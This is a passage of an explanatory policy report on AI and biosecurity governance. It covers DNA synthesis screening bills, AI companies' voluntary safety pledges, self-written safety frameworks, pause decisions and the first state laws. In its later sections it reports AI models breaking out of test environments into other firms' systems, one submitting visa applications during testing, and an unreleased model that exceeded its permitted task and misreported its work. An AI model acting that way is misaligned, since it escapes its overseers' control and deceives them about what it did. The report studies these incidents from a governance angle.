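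Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Neither had passed by 12 November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. A narrower bill on technical standards, H.R. 3029, passed the House in July, according to BillTrack50, but standards alone would not require anyone to screen.

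### Why companies asked for a law

In June 2026, scientists, security experts and business leaders published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record keeping compulsory. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page from FAI, one of the letter's two organisers.

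The letter reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) argues that AI could give many more people the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. It calls the evidence about the present threat "genuinely mixed" but predicts that the risk will grow. Even then, screening would be a barrier between a digital design and physical DNA. Records would help investigators trace an order that got through, and the prospect of being traced might deter misuse.

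DNA suppliers that already screen also have a commercial reason to want a law, because it would make their competitors pay for the same checks. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of the Senate bill, quotes Emily Leproust, the chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that most companies are good actors but some are not. The suppliers' position fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The AI companies gave up less by making their request, since the rules would apply to DNA suppliers rather than to them.

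Compulsory screening could also favour large suppliers over small ones. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) support binding rules but warn that established companies can more easily afford to comply. They suggest that independent screening services and public NIST standards would spare small suppliers from having to build their own systems.

Business groups have been less welcoming to state laws. In 2021 the Maryland Tech Council opposed a state bill that would have required suppliers to be certified, saying the matter needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state rules. The bill's sponsors withdrew it. The next year California passed a milder law that requires its state university system to write purchasing guidance favouring suppliers with safeguards.

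### Plans in Europe, Britain and New Zealand

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every business selling synthetic DNA in the European Union, whoever the buyer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. For a supplier with revenue of $200 million, the largest fine would be $10 million, more than 13 times the maximum damages for a company under the Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

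Since October 2024, Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. ARI reported in January 2026 that ministers would consider making screening mandatory. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require screening, but it has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that more than 700 suppliers operate worldwide and that only a small fraction have screening arrangements outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so. China has no national screening policy, but BGI, one of its largest suppliers, belongs to the consortium. American buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world market, so a law covering all of them would give many foreign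 suppliers a reason to screen, but it would not apply to suppliers that sell only to customers elsewhere.

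## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026, AI executives asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory, but their own companies' safety promises to governments have been voluntary. The companies made their first promises to the White House in 2023 and more at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six companies made a third set in September 2026, in an accord with President Trump.

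### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden announced safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed them that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place.

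*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, using wording from the White House document. The third promise refers to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model.

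| Promise | Tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders try to make models misbehave before release (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
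| Publish what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

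Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every test, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the test required.

One test is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak the weights. Anthropic passed because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme, though nobody checked how well the programme worked. Adobe failed because the researchers found nothing on the subject. Amazon also failed, because they found nothing that applied specifically to Nova, its main AI model. But Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and very probably watches for dishonest employees.

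The low score for weight security also needs careful interpretation. The paper reports zero for 11 of the 16 companies, but its charts show full marks for one of them, Palantir. Counting those marks would raise the average to 23 percent and leave ten companies at zero. Some of the others had little to protect, since Meta let anyone download the weights of its main model and several signatories mostly did not develop models.

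### What the scores can and cannot show

A company that acted without publishing anything scored zero. Only the sixth promise required publication, and security is the area where companies have the best excuse for withholding details. The 17 percent figure therefore measures disclosure more than security. But at least one company passed each security test, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. Anthropic has a web page listing what it has done on each of its promises, and any other signatory could easily publish one.

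The scoring was also generous in places. Companies whose models produce no sound or images automatically got full points for marking such content, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The researchers also searched for anything the companies had done since the start of 2023, so companies may have earned some points for work that began before the pledge.

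The difference between early and late signatories points to a selection effect. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so signing earlier explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the promises better.

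Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and their scores averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the late group, so signing early evidently did little to raise its score. Forum members also had an advantage because membership itself counted as evidence on two of the tests, worth almost 7 percentage points.

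Other observers had been less positive than the top scores suggest. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the AI news outlet Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI rewarded people for finding security flaws, but not for finding problems with its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta said it tested for related cyber abilities instead.

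The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had compressed its testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, because the White House document does not specify how much testing is enough.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

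In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises at the AI summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds and could change their approach if they publicly explained the change.

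The deadline made this promise much easier to check than most of those from 2023.

| Framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| August 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025, by the time of the Paris summit | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft only by the Paris summit | xAI |
| None in METR's March 2025 comparison | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

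Nine of the 16 companies met the deadline, according to a list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company promised a final version within three months. It published one in August 2025, more than three months late.

The timing suggests that the pledge had some effect, since five companies published frameworks, and xAI published its draft, within about a week of the summit. Sponsors of clinical trials similarly posted many of their results just before the legal deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before they signed, so their frameworks are not evidence of an effect. Frameworks published since January 2026 are weak evidence, because a California law now requires large developers to have them.

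The companies that missed the deadline suffered no visible penalty. Staff losses could explain Inflection's failure, since its founders and most of its employees had left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. Samsung and IBM almost certainly had enough staff to write a document.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Developers use model cards to report a model's abilities and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

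Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Critics complained that it left out the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the main subject of Google's own safety framework. Google published a fuller version on 28 April, almost five weeks after the model's release.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

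The wording of the commitments favours Google. Companies promised public transparency about how they assess risks, but neither these commitments nor the White House ones set a deadline for reporting on each model. Still, members of the public were already using the "experimental" model, and a safety report is much less useful to them a month later. Google had met the explicit Paris deadline for its framework, but it released the model before the safety report, which had no deadline.

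### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases getting into other organizations' computer systems without permission. On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

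1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
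4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord sets no penalty for noncompliance, and it originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. The accord can eventually become the basis for laws or regulations, but the signatories accepted its four points without waiting for either.

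The people making the promise largely wrote it. According to news reports summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials helped shape the text. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

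Parts of the accord asked for little that was new. Wang and colleagues' study covers five of the six signatories, and all five had already earned points for internal and external red-teaming by the end of 2024. The bigger changes are the board committee and the audit of a company's controls, as opposed to tests of its models, which could both make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

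However, the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four points requires the company to publish the findings. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies making such pledges report publicly on their actions, for example after six months.

A voluntary pledge can still create some legal risk, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers and the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

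### What the signatories have done since

The administration has followed up on the accord more actively than the Biden White House did on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring system. In October its AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

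On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the four points. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
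| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement because outsiders can at least ask in January whether each company has an auditor. But they are easy to meet. No date applies to the audit itself, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The last item commits a company only to "aim" to hold a meeting. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, a problem shared by commercial review boards for medical research.

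The deadlines remain voluntary. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one.

LaCasse's article also covers a newer British pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to the ten principles in December. The companies promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. This wording is even less precise than that of the 2023 commitments, and it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

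### The argument over self-regulation

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Londono (2026) regards the September accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. He thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Several other defenders told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a rule might work before enacting it. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. In DNA screening, the suppliers' voluntary practice did become the model for a federal funding condition, but that took about 15 years, and AI companies release new models every few months.

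The companies' own proposals undercut Trump's argument that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. Two weeks before the accord, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted companies to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. OpenAI was supporting a House bill that would require evaluators inside the companies. If models are hard to examine, their complexity is also a reason to doubt a company's unverified account of them.

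One critic, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports outside evaluation but told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change a company's behaviour. She wants common standards for measuring risk, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems. The accord includes a promise to fix problems, but no one outside the company can enforce that promise.

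Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. His argument about the race is the strongest. A company that would delay a risky model only if its rivals did the same needs to know what they are doing. The accord has the six companies meet regularly to agree on standards, which may help a little, but it gives none of them a right to see another's audit. It also does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers.

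### Did the companies keep only the cheap promises?

Individual test results in Wang and colleagues' study partly support the suspicion that companies kept the promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Fifteen listed prohibited uses, which helps protect a company when a customer misuses its product.

Very few companies met the criteria that would give someone else influence over a product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the US government, by letting its AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority, for instance through checks before a launch.

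But the burden of keeping a promise doesn't fully explain which ones companies kept. No company earned the point for helping the public understand AI, which would have been among the easiest promises to keep. Half the companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, although large technology companies can easily afford them. These promises may have been too vague, or too unimportant to anyone, for a company to bother documenting them. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted government testing without any legal duty to do so, even though it can delay a release and reveal embarrassing faults.

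The most expensive promise to keep is the one made in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control. It is also the hardest to assess from outside, because the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The September accord could make such decisions more visible within a company, since an auditor's warning would reach the board. But the accord's four points would not require the company to postpone a launch, even if the warning came a week beforehand.

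## Safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves

The most specific promise AI companies made in Seoul was to publish safety frameworks. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company still writes its own and can revise it.

### How a framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to help amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models, and if one has reached the threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before training it further. A person or group at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A final clause covers changes to the framework.

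Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects. Anthropic protects such models with classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. It also limits who can use the models without those blocks, rewards outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and guards the model weights against theft.

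The table compares that policy, in its July 2026 version, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models |
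| Who tests | The company, which reports on risks every three to six months | The company | The company |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Unclear from outside |
| Who approves changes | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group | The company |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, normally make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and a committee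 of the board oversees them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives.

Developers' own safety frameworks are a much weaker check than the review boards for research on people, because a board's refusal is final. At an AI company, the chief executive, who is also responsible for sales, can usually make the final decision on a model.

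### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October 2024 it reaffirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

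Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It now lists what the whole industry should do at each threshold, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

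The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. A footnote in the 2024 version had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic may have made the change when it did because the promise had become more likely to impose a real burden. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models, which Anthropic was already publishing by then. Later thresholds would probably have required far more expensive security.

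Several earlier changes had also loosened the policy. After its first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But a company that can move a deadline after missing it has much less reason to meet the next one.

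The new policy promises less restraint but more disclosure, and it adds some checks. Anthropic must publish its risk reports, show the full versions to at least 200 employees, and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

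### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has the dangers under control, in which case it will match their precautions. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing at other times too.

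These promises, including the promise to delay, cover only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating.

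The condition about competitors is also hard to satisfy. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of showing that its safeguards are strong, all five would succeed only about 33 percent of the time. One careless company is enough to free Anthropic from this promise, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

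OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in 2025. AGORA's policy database entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the first version, from December 2023, which limited the models OpenAI could release or keep developing according to their level of risk. It allowed release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the clause considerably, though OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

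Google has changed a promise about weapons in its AI principles, which are separate from its safety framework. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It removed this promise, along with the rest of its list of banned uses, in February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights. Google executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The new promise is much harder for outsiders to check, because they could have compared the old one with a weapons contract but would now have to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate".

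### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven AI researchers and governance experts gave the grades, and the institute averaged them.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
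| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely" (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). She also said Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same, but that overstates the policy, which leaves Anthropic free to pause at any time. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, had still not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

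In July, the American public radio station WBUR reported that AI companies had backed away from safety promises (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The broadcast was based on this same index, so it is not separate evidence.

The institute is not a neutral judge, because one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The panellists could also weigh the indicators as they liked. The grades are therefore best read as informed opinion. The claim about broken promises is firmer, at least for Anthropic, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of its policy.

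On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision on pausing. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, among the signatories. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Anthropic had already argued in its February policy that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. Anthropic's first place in the index does not refute the statement, because its grade, the best of nine, was a C+.

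### Safeguards and restrictions at Anthropic

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that its policy called ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. The protections include classifiers that run on every conversation, which use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers.

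The framework probably influenced this decision. Anthropic had described its planned protections seven months earlier, including classifiers, access controls and monitoring, so staff had a public target to prepare for. But it released the model on the day it announced the protections, with no visible delay. Eight days earlier, it had also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the blocks, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

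In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave access only to a closed network of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic gave up potential customers for its most capable model, although its framework probably did not require this, since none of the framework's thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic also had reason to fear blame for an attack, and the announcement drew attention to the model's capabilities. In June it released a successor with more safeguards, which it judged safe enough, but the US Commerce Department ordered that model suspended within days on national security grounds.

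In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost its contract with the Pentagon. Its limits on military use are narrow. Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school in Iran. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

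### The training pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

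On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

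The framework can explain part of this, because OpenAI had promised to protect Critical models during development as well as after release. But OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the break-in, before it assessed Astra as possibly Critical. Any company whose software had broken into another business would have reasons to stop and look for the fault, including the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI also concluded that it needed safeguards beyond its current framework. Product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

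Pressure from staff and investors is another possible explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released it within days. Less than a month passed between the first public warning and the release. OpenAI may have worked very quickly, but outsiders had little time to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

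Anthropic's pause that summer is harder to credit to a framework. In mid-August it was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after its models took unauthorised actions. It had dropped its general promise to pause six months earlier, and neither of its remaining promises to delay seems to have applied, so an alarming incident was evidently enough to make it stop some work without a commitment to do so.

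Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The word "lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

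### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model kept to the task it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

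This is the strongest case of a developer giving something up, because OpenAI had a finished model and planned to launch it the following month. But the loss was limited, because customers already had a new flagship. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI might also have rejected the model for commercial reasons alone, since businesses have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

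OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because of the timing. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, and the company signed the White House accord the day after confirming the decision. The two evaluations concerned the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability, so the decision probably came from the company's general release standards rather than a threshold in its framework. On the day the company confirmed the decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still drafting rules for doing so.

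### How companies respond to outside tests

All these decisions rested largely on evidence that only the company could see. Outside evaluators publish their findings, so it is possible to check how a developer responds when someone else finds a problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026.

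The researchers classified 211 of the findings as possible safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. They looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each of the 179, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. They found none for 154 of them, or 86 percent.

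A company that fixed a problem without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, the other 77, or 43 percent of all findings, would still have had none. Secrecy is also a poor excuse for not responding in many of these cases, because the evaluator had already published the problem.

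OpenAI has since announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the Harvard study, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for publishing results and settling disputes, which could make it easier to see whether OpenAI acts on what the evaluators find.

Governments have rarely taken binding action. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

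## The first binding laws on frontier AI

California was the first American state to make AI developers legally answerable for their own safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect a year later. The European Union also has binding rules, which companies can meet by following a voluntary code.

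### How a company's document becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). For example, if a company promises in its published framework that outside experts will test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks state law, even though California never required the test.

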